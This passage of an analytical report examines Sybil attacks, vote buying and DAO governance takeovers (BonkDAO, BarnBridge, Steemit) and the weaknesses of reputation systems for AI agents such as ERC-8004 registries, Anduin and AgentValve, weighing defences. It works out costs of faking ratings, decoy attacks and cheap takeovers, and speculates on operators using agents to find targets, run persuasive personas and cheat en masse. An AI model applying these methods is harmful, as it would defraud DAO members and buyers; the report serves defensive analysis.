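so splitting always pays if it is free. A platform can favour small holders only if it knows which accounts belong to the same person, and that takes an identity check.

### Do fees make splitting too expensive?

Splitting isn't quite free, because the attacker pays fees to fill each account and to vote from it. Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Concave is the New Linear*, worked out whether these fees could rescue quadratic voting. If each account costs *c* tokens in fees, the attacker does best by putting another *c* tokens in it. Half the budget then goes on fees, and a budget of *A* tokens buys

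*A*/(2√*c*)

votes. With 10,000 tokens and a fee of one token, the attacker can fill 5,000 accounts and cast 5,000 votes. If the fee rises to four tokens, the attacker can fill 1,250 accounts with four tokens each and cast 2,500 votes. Quadrupling the fee only halves the votes, and an attacker with twice the budget still gets twice as many.

Bennett and colleagues also took ten recent proposals from each of five large DAOs and calculated the cost of matching all the votes cast. For Uniswap, a decentralised exchange, the average was $302.6 million with one vote per token, but $74,900 with quadratic voting and split accounts. In a single account, $74,900 would have provided 1/259 of the votes needed. Because votes grow with the square root of the tokens held, an attacker with one account would have needed about 259² times as much money, or roughly $5 billion. Compared with one vote per token,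 quadratic voting would therefore make Uniswap much harder to take over if everyone had one account, but much easier if people can split their tokens.

These results are calculated from past votes rather than observed in real attacks. They assume that honest holders don't split their own tokens or turn out in larger numbers to stop the attacker. But the gap is so large that higher turnout would probably not close it.

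An identity check raises *c* from a network fee to the price of a verified account. If the fee is $0.60 and a rented account costs $30, the same budget buys about a seventh as many votes. The number of people willing to rent out their accounts also limits the attacker. Quadratic voting with an identity check could work for a modest treasury, but an attacker may still find the rent worth paying if the treasury is large.

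### Matching donations

In quadratic funding, the organiser adds up the square roots of a project's donations and squares the total. A matching fund pays the difference between this figure and what the donors gave. One person who gives $100 attracts no matching money, because (√100)² is $100. If the same person gives $1 from each of 100 accounts, the figure is 100² = $10,000, so the match is $9,900. If that person also owns the project, they get the donations back.

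Real funds are limited. Suppose a fund has $50,000 to share in proportion to these matches, and the only other project has 200 honest donors who give $5 each. The operator gives $1 from each account:

| Operator's accounts | Matching money received | Profit if accounts are free | Profit if each costs $30 to rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $2,370 | $2,370 | −$630 |
| 400 | $22,250 | $22,250 | $10,250 |

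Four times as many accounts bring in more than nine times as much money. An identity check that adds $30 per account therefore stops the smaller attack but not the larger one. A cap on each project's match would help, though an operator could then enter several projects.

Idena's later staking rewards also favoured small holders, because the rewards grew more slowly than the stake. If rewards grow with the stake to the power of 0.9, for example, someone who splits a stake equally among 500 accounts earns 86% more than someone who keeps it in one. Idena's regular tests of personhood limited such splitting, but couldn't stop operators who already controlled pools of other people's accounts from doing it.

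### Buying votes on Steemit

Steemit, a blogging site built on the Steem blockchain, used votes to decide how much to pay authors. Each vote was weighted by how many tokens the voter had locked, so an operator with a thousand empty accounts could not influence payouts. Withdrawing locked tokens took 13 weeks. In August 2018 the site distributed about 53,800 tokens a day, worth some $134,500 at that year's typical price. Authors received 75% of a post's reward, and the people who voted for it shared the rest.

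Authors could buy votes instead. If a large holder's vote moved $10 of the pool to a post, the author received $7.50, so the author profited by buying the vote for less than that, however bad the post was.

Li and Palanisamy (2019), in *Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms*, measured this trade using the 18.2 million transfers that users made between March 2016 and August 2018. They looked for payments whose message contained only a link to a recent post by the sender, then checked whether the recipient voted for that post within seven days of its publication, the period in which votes earned rewards. They found that 2.94 million transfers, or 16.17% of the total, met both conditions.

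The figure is a share of transfers, not of votes or money. It is strong evidence of vote buying, because a payment and a link followed by a vote for the linked post have few innocent explanations. It is weaker evidence that the sellers were bots, though many had names containing words such as "boost" or "upvote", and the busiest made 113,068 of these trades and earned nearly $1 million. The method misses votes that authors bought with another currency.

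Stake weighting had made empty accounts worthless, but it also let large holders rent out their voting weight, so the sellers did not need their own stake. They made regular payments to large holders, one of whom earned more than $1.5 million.

Kiayias, Livshits and colleagues (2018), in *A Puff of Steem*, simulated how selfish voters could affect the site's rankings. They started with 100 honest voters and 100 posts, and placed a post that nobody liked at the bottom of the list. They then added between one and 100 selfish voters who voted only for that post. The post rose in the ranking, and above a certain number of selfish voters, adding a few more made the whole ranking much worse. Each selfish voter had as much stake as an honest one, so the simulation shows what a group with real money can do, but not that accounts without stake have any effect.

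Kiayias and colleagues proved that even when everyone votes honestly, the best-liked post may not come first if voters have unequal stakes. With equal stakes, the system can reliably rank only 70 posts, because a voter needs about 2.4 hours to recover from each full-strength vote and each post is open for a week.

In August 2019 Steem raised the voters' share of rewards from 25% to 50%. It also gave accounts some free downvotes and cut the payout per vote for posts with little support. Suppose one holder's vote accounts for a post's entire $10 reward. Before the change, the holder earned $10 by voting for their own post and $2.50 by voting for someone else's. The change raised the $2.50 to $5, so voting for their own post paid twice as much instead of four times as much. Hive, a blockchain that split from Steem in March 2020, started with the same rules. The rules made vote buying less attractive,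 but it is unclear how much of it they stopped.

### How an attacker bought BonkDAO's vote

BonkDAO managed a community treasury of BONK, a token on the Solana blockchain. A proposal needed yes votes equal to 1% of the token's supply, and the software carried out its instructions as soon as the vote closed. Rekt's *BonkDAO*, an anonymous account on a site that covers crypto losses, gives this sequence:

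1. On 30 June 2026 somebody submitted a proposal that presented itself as a reform and promised rewards to people who voted yes. It also contained an instruction to send 4.43 trillion BONK to the submitter's wallet.
2. On 4 and 5 July another wallet acquired about 882 billion BONK, mostly on exchanges and partly by borrowing.
3. On 6 July that wallet voted yes. The proposal received three yes votes with a combined weight of 882.4 billion BONK, just above the required 880 billion. The no votes came to 0.7 billion.
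4. The vote closed at 09:42 UTC, and the treasury's tokens moved immediately.

Halborn, a security company, also puts the purchase at about $4.4 million. BonkDAO estimated its loss at $20 million, according to The Block's *BonkDAO loses $20 million following 'malicious governance proposal' attack* (2026).

Only seven wallets voted, out of about 18,000 members, so the 2.9% turnout must be counted in tokens, not people. Nearly all of the winning votes came from one wallet. The attacker did not need fake accounts, and an identity check would not have helped unless it also changed how the DAO counted votes.

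### What an attack really costs

After the vote, the attacker still held the tokens bought for $4.4 million and could sell them. Rekt reports that the voting wallet sold $5.3 million of BONK about an hour later. That figure looks too high, because the whole voting stake was worth only about $3.9 million at the price Rekt uses for the treasury. Hypernative's *The Bonk DAO Governance Drain* (2026) says the attacker withdrew the entire stake, which it values at $4.09 million. Either way, the attacker apparently recovered most of the purchase price.

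The cost of buying a vote is therefore

*Q*(*p*₀ − *p*₁) + fees

where *Q* is the number of tokens, *p*₀ the price the attacker pays and *p*₁ the price at which the attacker later sells them. Fees include interest on any borrowed tokens. In the BonkDAO case the stolen treasury was also in BONK, so a fall in price would reduce its value too. With a stake of $4.4 million and a treasury of $20 million, the results would be:

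| Fall in price before the attacker sells | Loss on the stake | Value of the stolen tokens | Profit before fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.44 million | $18 million | $17.56 million |
| 50% | $2.2 million | $10 million | $7.8 million |
| 90% | $3.96 million | $2 million | −$1.96 million |

The attacker would have only broken even if BONK's price had fallen by about 82%. It fell by more than 10% over the next day, according to Rekt, but by far less than 82%. The attacker's profit is unknown because about $19 million of the stolen tokens were moved to a new shared wallet instead of being sold.

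Attackers can also avoid the risk of a falling price. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) notes that a trader could short-sell a token, or bet that its price will fall, and then vote for something harmful. In April 2022 an attacker used a flash loan to take about $182 million from Beanstalk Farms. A borrower takes out and repays a flash loan within a single transaction, so the attacker held the votes too briefly for a fall in the price to matter.

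### A $600 takeover

Buying enough stake to control a neglected DAO can cost very little. On 15 July 2026 an attacker locked about 32,000 BarnBridge tokens, worth roughly $600, and passed what looked like a routine software upgrade. Blockaid's *Governance Takeovers* explains that the upgrade replaced one of BarnBridge's programs with the attacker's own. Years earlier, users had given BarnBridge permission to move their USDC, and many had never revoked that permission. The attacker used these permissions to take about $777,000 from some 50 wallets.

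The cheap votes and forgotten permissions suggest that few people were still paying attention to BarnBridge, though Blockaid doesn't call it dormant. The stolen money was in users' own wallets, so the size of a DAO's treasury can understate what an attacker stands to gain.

Blockaid counted at least seven takeovers between 9 June and 6 August 2026, with total losses of about $22 million. BonkDAO accounts for most of that sum, so the figures are better evidence that the method is spreading than that a typical attack causes large losses. Blockaid sells a product to prevent such attacks, so it has a reason to emphasise them.

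### Which remedies would have worked?

A higher quorum (the minimum vote needed for a decision) makes an attack more expensive but doesn't fully protect against one. If BonkDAO had required 10% of the supply, the attacker would have needed at least $44 million, and probably more because such large purchases would have pushed up the price. But the attacker could still have sold the tokens afterwards. A price fall of about 31% would have made the attack unprofitable, compared with 82% under the actual quorum.

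High quorums also block honest decisions. Bennett and colleagues cite research finding that holders typically vote with only about 5% of a DAO's circulating tokens. In October 2026 the Abracadabra DAO passed a proposal to close the project only on its second attempt, after cutting its quorum from 3 billion tokens to 300 million (Harrison, 2026, *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol*). A sensible compromise is to require a high quorum only for decisions that move a lot of money or replace important software.

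A delay between the vote and its execution gives people time to object, but it only helps if somebody notices the problem and has the power to stop it. BonkDAO's members had six days to read the transfer instruction, and none of them warned the others in time. A delay after the vote would have helped mainly because the attacker's huge yes vote was easier to notice than the text of the proposal.

Attackers can also hide their voting power until the end of a vote. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) describes a July 2024 attack on Compound, a lending service. The attackers had bought tokens through 29 wallets over four months. Members of Compound's forum suspected them of holding about 325,000 tokens, but they had more than 680,000, and they cast most of their votes in the last 34 minutes. Splitting the tokens among wallets gained them no votes,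 but it probably helped conceal how many they had, so Sybil accounts can still be useful under stake-weighted voting. A DAO can counter late votes by extending the deadline when a proposal reaches its quorum near the end.

Compound's token holders later appointed someone with the power to veto proposals. A veto would probably have stopped the BonkDAO attack if its holder had been paying attention. But a veto brings back a trusted authority, who might block honest proposals or lose control of the key.

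Requiring voters to lock their tokens addresses the resale problem, because an attacker can't sell before the price falls. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, studied 48 DAOs and found that none of those that lock tokens had suffered an attack by someone buying votes. This is encouraging, but they chose DAOs with large treasuries and excluded any that had not held a vote for six months. Neglected DAOs are the cheapest to attack, so the sample leaves out the cases where locking is most likely to fail. The BarnBridge attacker locked tokens and risked only $600 by doing so.

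Locking can also concentrate votes in intermediaries. Holders who dislike locking can use an intermediary, which locks their tokens, gets the votes and gives them tradable substitutes. Pahari and colleagues found that one intermediary, Convex, controlled 53% of the voting power in the Curve DAO, and another, Aura, controlled 65% in Balancer. An attacker who took over such an intermediary might not need to buy the DAO's own tokens.

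The next table applies these remedies to the two cases. Its answers are untested judgements based on how each attack worked.

| Remedy | BonkDAO | BarnBridge |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the quorum | Might have deterred the attacker, who would have needed $44 million or more | Little use, because the votes would still have cost only about $6,000 |
| Delay after the vote | Likely to help, given the size of the yes vote | Helpful only if somebody was watching |
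| Locked tokens | A larger risk for the attacker, but still less than the treasury was worth | Already required, and did not stop the attack |
| Veto | Likely to stop it | Likely to stop it, if the DAO still had an active veto holder |

A DAO can also limit what one vote can do, for example by capping monthly payments from the treasury so that a successful attacker gets only a small part of it before others respond. Bennett and colleagues suggest requiring approval both from token holders and from a minimum number of verified people. An attacker would then have to buy tokens and rent enough identities. At $30 each, 1,000 identities would add $30,000 to the cost. That would have made the BarnBridge attack less attractive but would hardly have mattered to BonkDAO's attacker.

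### What agents change

Agents don't give an attacker more capital, so they can't multiply votes as they can multiply accounts. But they could make it much cheaper to find a DAO whose votes cost less than the assets those votes control. The quorum, token price, treasury and execution delay are usually public. Suppose one DAO in 500 is worth attacking, and a person paid $50 an hour needs two hours to check each one. Finding a target would then cost $50,000. If an agent can do each check for $1, the search costs $500, and a treasury of $20,000 becomes worth looking for.

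There may be many potential targets. Rekt says that more than 800 DAOs use the same voting platform as BonkDAO, with the same 1% quorum, but it gives no source, and many of those treasuries may be empty. Published accounts of the BonkDAO and BarnBridge attacks don't mention AI agents, so the use of agents to find targets is an inference from the public data and the low cost of searching it.

Delegation may let an operator gain voting power without capital. Many DAOs let holders assign their votes to a representative while keeping their tokens. An operator could use agents to run several helpful, well-informed personas and persuade real holders to delegate votes to them. Agents could also fill a DAO's forum with apparent supporters of a proposal, since stake weighting protects the vote count but not the discussion before it.

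Evidence from Steemit suggests that this kind of adaptation is realistic. *Posting Bot Detection on Blockchain-based Social Media Platform using Machine Learning Techniques* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2020) reports that downvotes made crude spam unprofitable, and that posting bots responded by writing more meaningful posts that looked human. This happened before language models made such posts easy to produce.

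Defenders could use AI agents too, to read every new proposal, compare its description with its instructions, and warn members if the instructions would send money to an unfamiliar wallet. Ordinary monitoring software has already helped stop one similar attack. Earlier in 2026, somebody proposed replacing core programs of hyUSD, a little-used token in the Reserve system, with unverified code. Hypernative, which supplied the monitoring, says its software raised an alert as soon as the proposal appeared. Reserve's developers told the community, holders staked enough tokens to outvote the attacker, and the attacker withdrew within 24 hours.

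Faridi (2026) reports in *Binance Security Team Intervenes To Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat* that in August 2026 Binance's security team spotted a suspicious proposal that threatened a treasury of about $1.2 million, with less than 48 hours left. Both success stories come from companies describing their own work, and neither includes how many attacks such monitoring misses. Monitoring also needs people who can act on a warning. An agent could have flagged BonkDAO's transfer instruction on the first day, giving the DAO's 18,000 members nearly a week to organise a no vote. In an abandoned DAO, the warning might not reach anyone with enough tokens to stop the attack.

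## Can a reputation score be made expensive to fake?

BonkDAO's attacker bought a winning vote in two days. Reputation systems base influence on past behaviour, and a record of that should take longer to build. But most of them calculate a score from other participants' ratings or payments, which an operator can provide using more fake accounts.

### Copying the whole network

A scoring rule is Sybil-proof if nobody can move up the ranking by adding fake identities. Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric rule is Sybil-proof, except useless ones that rank everybody equally. Traupman explains that a rule is symmetric if renaming the participants leaves their scores unchanged, which seems fair because scores then depend only on who rated whom. Xia and Wang (2026) point out in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* that the result covers Google's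 PageRank and similar scores.

The proof works by copying the whole network. Suppose a network has four members, and Ann has the highest score and Mal the lowest. Mal creates four fake accounts and has them rate one another just as the four real members do. One of them, Ann 2, has the same place in the copy that Ann has in the original. Swapping the names of the real members and their copies would leave the pattern of ratings unchanged, so a symmetric rule must give Ann and Ann 2 equal scores. Mal, who ranked below Ann, now controls an account that ties with her.

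A more sophisticated formula doesn't help, because the argument doesn't depend on the formula. Taking the dates of ratings into account could help, since Mal can't backdate the fake ones, but a patient operator can create the copy long before using it.

The trick fails if the rule starts from a chosen trusted member. Suppose the score measures how much trust reaches each account from Ann, passing from one member to the next. Nobody in the original network trusts anyone in the copy, so Ann 2 scores zero. If an honest member trusts Mal a little, Mal can pass that trust on to the fake accounts but can't increase it. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) reports that Cheng and Friedman showed certain rules of this asymmetric kind to be Sybil-proof.

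Somebody then has to choose the trusted member. If each user starts from their own contacts, no central authority is needed, but the same account has a different score for every user. That works for someone choosing a supplier. A platform that pays rewards needs a single list of recipients, so it would have to choose the starting accounts itself, which would make it a trusted authority again.

### A rating for a quarter of a cent

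ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries that give AI agents an identity and let others rate them. The registries opened on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and a few days later on two cheaper blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, June 2026) covers every registration and rating on the three chains up to 13 May. By then the registries held 173,473 agents and about 155,000 ratings. Most of the agents were placeholders. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description and offered at least one service.

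Anyone can rate an agent except its owner and the owner's authorised operators. An owner can get round this by sending a little money to a new address and rating the agent from there. Reviewers don't need to put down a deposit or have used the agent.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil accounts | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
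| Ratings that came from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no other ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of lifting an agent's score to 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

To see why lifting a score is so cheap, suppose an agent has *n* ratings with a mean of *m*, and buyers consider only agents with a mean of at least *t*. If the highest possible rating is *v*, then *k* extra top ratings change the mean to (*nm* + *kv*)/(*n* + *k*). This reaches *t* when

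*k* = *n*(*t* − *m*)/(*v* − *t*), rounded up.

An agent with 10 ratings and a mean of 80 needs *k* = 10 × 10/10 = 10 more ratings at the maximum of 100 to reach a threshold of 90. These bring its mean to (800 + 1,000)/20 = 90. At the median fee per rating, they cost 55 cents on Ethereum and less than 3 cents on Base. Raising the threshold to 95 triples the number of ratings needed to 30, which still cost only 8 cents on Base.

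Most agents have far fewer than ten ratings. Xiong and colleagues found that a single top rating was enough to raise the median agent's score to 90 on each chain, so the last row of the table equals the cost of one rating.

The calculation understates how easy the score is to fake, because it assumes a maximum rating of 100 that the registry doesn't enforce. The attacker in the example could submit one rating of 190 instead of ten ratings of 100. Competitors can also ruin an agent's score with an extreme negative rating. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce its mean to zero.

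Capping ratings or using the median instead of the mean would stop this. But an attacker can control a median with only about as many fake ratings as there are honest ones. For an agent with ten honest ratings on Base, that again costs about 3 cents. The attacker could even use Cheng and Friedman's trick on all of Base. Copying its 122,798 ratings would cost about $330 in fees, plus the cost of registering the copied agents.

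The standard includes a warning that an unfiltered average invites Sybil attacks, but it leaves the filtering to others. It also lets people record whatever they like, including response times and dollar revenue, so an unfiltered average may be meaningless even without an attack.

The amounts at stake are also small. Among agents on Base with payments that Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median agent had received $0.70 and the mean was $16.74. The median is 259 times the cost of a fake rating, which makes manipulation affordable. These figures don't show how much an attacker could steal, because they cover past income and leave out many payments.

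Ratings could be required to include a proof of payment, but even a genuine proof would be weak evidence of a real purchase, because owners can pay their own agents from another wallet and lose only the fee. The registry doesn't check the proofs, and at least 98.7% of the ratings on each chain came with neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, 770 ratings did claim a proof of payment, but 92.6% of these came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among ratings with no evidence.

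### Could exchanges explain the flagged reviewers?

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose first money came from the same source, either directly or through other addresses. They excluded sources that were smart contracts (programs on the blockchain), but exchanges usually pay withdrawals from ordinary addresses, so honest customers of one exchange could look like a single operator, as in the search for airdrop farms. Tracing the money back through several addresses makes this mistake more likely, because many chains of payments begin at an exchange.

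The Ethereum figure seems the most vulnerable to this error. Flagged reviewers there averaged fewer than three ratings each, while the others averaged about eleven. Honest users who rarely wrote reviews and happened to share an exchange would fit that pattern, but so would disposable fake accounts.

The evidence is much stronger on BNB Smart Chain, where the 45 or so flagged reviewers wrote about 630 ratings each. One source had funded 20 reviewers who together wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of the chain's total. Of those ratings, 73% had the same score of 70, so they can hardly be treated as 20 independent opinions.

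The rule can also miss real farms. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets did nothing afterwards. This is a very clear example of a farm, but the rule excludes its type of funding source.

Controlling many wallets doesn't prove an intention to deceive. A monitoring company might use them to record whether agents respond. Among agents that also had other ratings, flagged ratings raised scores by a median of 11 points on Ethereum, which looks like promotion. They lowered scores by about 9 points on BNB Smart Chain and hardly changed them on Base. It is unclear what the mass reviewers on those two chains were trying to achieve.

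The three percentages are best read as the share of reviewers who had a common source of money. Repeating the analysis without known exchanges would give a better estimate of how many were Sybil accounts. The cost of manipulation follows from the fees and the scoring rule, so it doesn't depend on these percentages.

Xiong and colleagues propose limiting the influence of all reviewers with a common funder, but this remedy has the same problem. If the limit applied to exchanges, thousands of honest customers might count as a single reviewer. If it didn't, operators could fund their accounts through exchanges, as the ROBO farm did.

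### Starting from services a buyer already pays

A payment is harder to fake than a rating only if the attacker can't get the money back. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, November 2026) uses this principle to rank services that agents buy through x402, a protocol for paying inside a web request. The paper comes from the research arm of Circle, which issues USDC, the token used for most of these payments, so Circle would benefit if this market became safer.

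Anduin gives each buyer a different ranking. Suppose Alice has paid a weather service $4. Bob has paid $8 to the same weather service and $8 to a map service that Alice has never used. Anduin treats these payments as pipes that carry trust from Alice to the weather service, then to Bob, then to the map service. Each pipe is as wide as the total payment. The map service's score is the most trust that can flow to it from Alice, which is 4 because all the trust has to pass through her $4 pipe.

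If Carol has paid each service $1, the score is still 4, so this strict version produces many ties. Ramji and colleagues offer two looser versions. One counts Alice's $4 separately for Bob and Carol, which gives 4 + 1 = 5. The "amplified" version multiplies Alice's $4 by the number of buyers who have paid both services, here two. Bob's pipes can carry 8, so the map service scores 8.

Now suppose the map service is fake. The security proof assumes that the attacker owns none of the services Alice has paid, and that no honest buyer has paid the fake one. It then goes as follows:

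1. Trust can reach the fake service only through buyers who have paid it. These all belong to the attacker.
2. Trust can reach the attacker's buyers only through services that Alice has paid, all of which are honest. It therefore has to cross the payments that the attacker's buyers made to those services. Call the total of these payments *m*.
3. If we cut these links, no route from Alice to the fake service remains. The total flow can't be larger than the capacity of the links we cut, which is *m*.

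The fake service's score is therefore at most *m*. An attacker who pays honest services $5 gets a score of at most 5, whether the money comes from one account or 1,000. The fake buyers can pay the fake service millions of dollars, since the attacker gets it all back, but those payments lie beyond the cut and can't raise the limit. The same limit applies to the looser versions, because they widen only the pipes that leave Alice.

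### How well does Anduin work?

Ramji and colleagues collected 66 million x402 payments from 16 blockchains between 23 March and 26 August 2026. The payments totaled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent. The researchers ranked providers using data from the 90 days before 21 June and compared the rankings with what buyers did over the next 30 days. In that time, 813 buyers paid an established provider they had never used before. The researchers also calculated how much an attacker would have to spend to put a fake provider at the top of all 813 buyers' lists.

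| Ranking method | Buyers whose next new provider ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a place in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total usage | 3.7% | $217,539 | $848 |
| Spending by buyers with a provider in common | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of buyers with a provider in common | 23.2% | $358 | $100 |
| Anduin, strict | 4.8% | $4,673 | $1,701 |
| Anduin, separate count for each buyer | 20.0% | $4,330 | $961 |
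| Anduin, amplified | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,145 |

The amplified version predicts purchases about as well as a standard recommendation method that counts buyers with a provider in common, and it costs 23 times as much to manipulate. But that cost, $8,259, is only about $10 per buyer, and an attacker can target just the most valuable buyers. One buyer accounted for $12,612 of the $41,331 that all 813 had spent, and reaching first place on that buyer's list alone would cost $291.

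The accuracy figures measure how well Anduin predicts what people buy, not whether they are satisfied. In the payment data, 51% of pairs of buyers and providers had only one payment between them. Some of those buyers may have left disappointed, but their payments still count in the provider's favour. Counting the different days on which a buyer paid would partly solve this problem. It also predicted purchases slightly better (25.5%), and an attacker would have to wait as well as pay.

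The 813 buyers are also a small and unusual group. Only 3,656 of the 136,646 buyers in the 90 days of data made any payment in the following month.

The proof's assumptions cause more serious difficulties. Suppose an attacker offers a cheap, genuine service as a decoy, and Alice pays $1 for it. One of the services she trusts now belongs to the attacker. In the strict version, this can add at most 1 to the score of the attacker's other services. But in the amplified version, 100 fake buyers can each pay $1 to the decoy and $1 to the fake service, which adds 100 to the fake service's score. The attacker gets all this money back except the fees, which come to about $3.40 for the 200 payments at the average of 1.7 cents that Ramji and colleagues use. A decoy can therefore cheaply defeat the versions that predict purchases well.

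An attacker who pays honest services to build a reputation also receives those services, so the money isn't entirely wasted. An operator who needs weather data anyway gets the reputation at no extra cost.

Finally, the proof limits the score of each fake provider but not how many there can be. Once the attacker's buyers have paid the honest services, they can send money to ten fake providers instead of one, and Anduin will score each separately. Taking the top ten places should therefore cost little more than taking first place.

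### When trust gets used up

This last weakness matters a lot for platforms that pay rewards. Suppose a platform starts the flow of trust from accounts it has checked, and pays $20 to every account with a score of at least 50. An operator whose account scores 100 links it to 1,000 fake accounts. If the platform scores each account separately, every fake account can reach 100, and the operator collects $20,000 from them. A scoring rule can therefore be Sybil-proof, meaning that extra identities never score higher than the original, and still fail to limit the number of rewards. If each reward used up 50 units of trust, the operator could collect only two rewards.

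AgentValve, by Zhang and colleagues, represents reputation as limited capacity on links. It does use up trust, although it applies this to purchases. It builds on Bazaar, a system by Post, Shah and Mislove, which calculates reputations in online marketplaces from the flow through past successful transactions. Anduin advises a buyer on which provider to choose, while AgentValve refuses a payment if there isn't enough trust to cover it.

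Suppose honest users have extended $20 of trust to an attacker's side of the network. If somebody pays one of the attacker's services $15, AgentValve reserves $15 of that trust, so honest users can pay all the attacker's other services at most $5 for now. What happens next depends on the buyer:

- After a good report, the $15 becomes available again, and the buyer extends another $15 of trust directly to the service.
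- After a bad report, the $15 of trust is gone for good.
- If the buyer doesn't report by the deadline, the $15 becomes available again.

The last rule could let an attacker steal repeatedly. If buyers don't notice the fraud before the deadline, the trust comes back and the attacker can take another $15. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their design limits how much is at risk at any one time, but not the total that people can lose. Software agents buying data may well not notice in time that the data is wrong.

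Malicious buyers can file false bad reports to destroy trust between honest users. AgentValve limits this damage to a multiple of what the attackers have paid honest providers. For example, if a payment can pass through at most six links, $10 of payments can destroy at most $50 of trust. Attackers can also stop honest buyers from using trust by repeatedly reserving it and letting the deadline pass.

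AgentValve's protection also blocks honest payments. Zhang and colleagues built a test network of 1,055 participants from Ethereum transactions and tried 100 payments between pairs of them. Even with the most generous limits on the routes, only half went through, and 44% would have failed under any limits because there was too little trust between the two sides. In a larger and denser artificial network, nearly all payments succeeded. Real buyers' payments would probably succeed more often than the Ethereum test suggests, because 87% of the transfers in the underlying data were between participants who had dealt with each other before.

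A common payment costs about $0.04 to $0.21 in fees on Ethereum. That is reasonable for a $20 purchase but at least four times the median x402 payment. Using a cheaper blockchain or checking only the larger payments would help.

### Who pays for distrusting newcomers?

A participant with a bad score can abandon the account and open a new one, which is called whitewashing. Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2011), in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, treat it as one of three main threats to reputation systems, alongside false feedback and Sybil attacks. If new accounts are free, a system can't treat newcomers much better than known cheats, because the cheats would open new accounts to get the better treatment.

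Suppose a dishonest provider can take $50 from buyers before bad reports end the business. To make this unprofitable, a new account has to cost at least $50. An honest provider making a profit of $5 a month would then need ten months to earn back the fee, and many would not join. Half the agents on Base with traceable payments received no more than $0.70 in the registry's first three months, so even a $1 fee would have exceeded their receipts.

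AgentValve charges newcomers according to how much trust they want. For example, a new provider can pay a non-refundable $10 fee and get $10 of initial trust from one of a set of accounts that the system assumes are honest. An attacker who pays this fee and then steals $10 only breaks even, while an honest provider can start with a small fee and earn more trust from satisfied buyers. But the attacker makes a profit if the first theft goes unreported and the trust is restored, because they can then steal again.

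Anduin doesn't charge newcomers, but it doesn't help them much either. A buyer gets a ranking only after making a first payment. A new provider has no score with a buyer until someone who has paid one of the same providers also pays the new one. An honest provider could get a score the same way an attacker would, by buying from popular services and then from itself. Anduin has no way to distinguish the two, so its protection works a bit like an advertising fee.

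A platform can make a fresh start expensive in less wasteful ways. A refundable deposit of $50 costs an honest provider only $2.50 a year at 5% interest, but somebody has to decide who loses the deposit. A platform could also let newcomers in for free and limit them to small payments, so that a cheat gains perhaps $2 per account instead of $50. Or it could require proof of personhood and give everyone one free start. A cheat would then have to rent another person's identity for each new start, which might cost $30. Proof of personhood would not show whether a provider's service is good, though.

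A reputation requirement partly defeats the purpose of an airdrop, because it favours people with a long history and operators who prepared their accounts early. A project could instead pay newcomers a small amount immediately and more as they build a history, so that a new fake account is worth little.

### Building trust before cheating

Even a perfectly accurate score describes only past behavior. A provider can behave well until buyers trust it with a large sum and then keep the money. In AgentValve, a provider that makes ten $10 sales to a satisfied buyer earns $100 of direct trust from that buyer. At a 20% profit margin, it also makes $20 on those sales, so it profits from building its reputation. It can then accept a $100 order, which is within AgentValve's limit, and deliver nothing.

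Whether this pays depends on what the provider loses by cheating. A provider that gets caught can either leave the market and give up its future profits, or start again and build a new reputation. It will choose whichever costs less. Cheating therefore pays if

*L* > the smaller of π*T* and *F*

where *L* is the amount it can take, π is its monthly profit from honest business, *T* is the number of months it expects to continue, and *F* is the cost of building a new reputation. If it makes $5 a month, expects to continue for a year and could replace its reputation for $50, cheating pays as soon as it can take more than $50. Raising the cost of a fresh start to $60 would help a little. Raising it further would only hurt honest newcomers, because the cheat would leave instead of starting again. The platform would do better to limit how much a provider can take at once.

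Agents make it cheaper to maintain honest behaviour on many accounts. An operator could have agents run 1,000 small services that really work, then cheat with all of them on the same day, before the first bad reports arrive. A reputation system would have no misconduct to record until that day. If each service can take $100, the operator collects $100,000. There seems to be no published case of this, and it would require much more work than posting fake ratings.

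An operator may be able to buy a reputation instead of building one. An ERC-8004 identity is a token that its owner can transfer, and the ratings belong to the identity, so someone could buy an agent with a good record and use that record to cheat. The ledger records the transfer, so the agent's customers could ignore ratings from before it, but only if their software checks for transfers.

A good record can also mislead people when the agent moves to a different kind of work. Xia and Wang studied systems that score agents separately for each skill. When such a system has little evidence about one skill, it borrows evidence from related skills and gives it less weight. Suppose an agent has one perfect result in a cheap skill and has never tried a valuable one. If the borrowed evidence has weight β, the agent's score for the valuable skill is

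(β × 1 × 1)/(β × 1) = 1

where the numerator is the weight times the number of results times the score, and the denominator is the weight times the number of results. The weight cancels out, so the agent gets a perfect score however little the system trusts borrowed evidence.

In Xia and Wang's test, this attack sent tasks to an agent with almost none of the best agent's ability, raising the average loss in ability from 0 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker didn't have to lie, because the results in the cheap skill could be genuine. A rule against counting results in other skills until an agent has tried the valuable one limits the attack. The agent can get round the rule by first doing some work that uses the valuable skill, but this at least makes the attacker pay for evidence of that skill.

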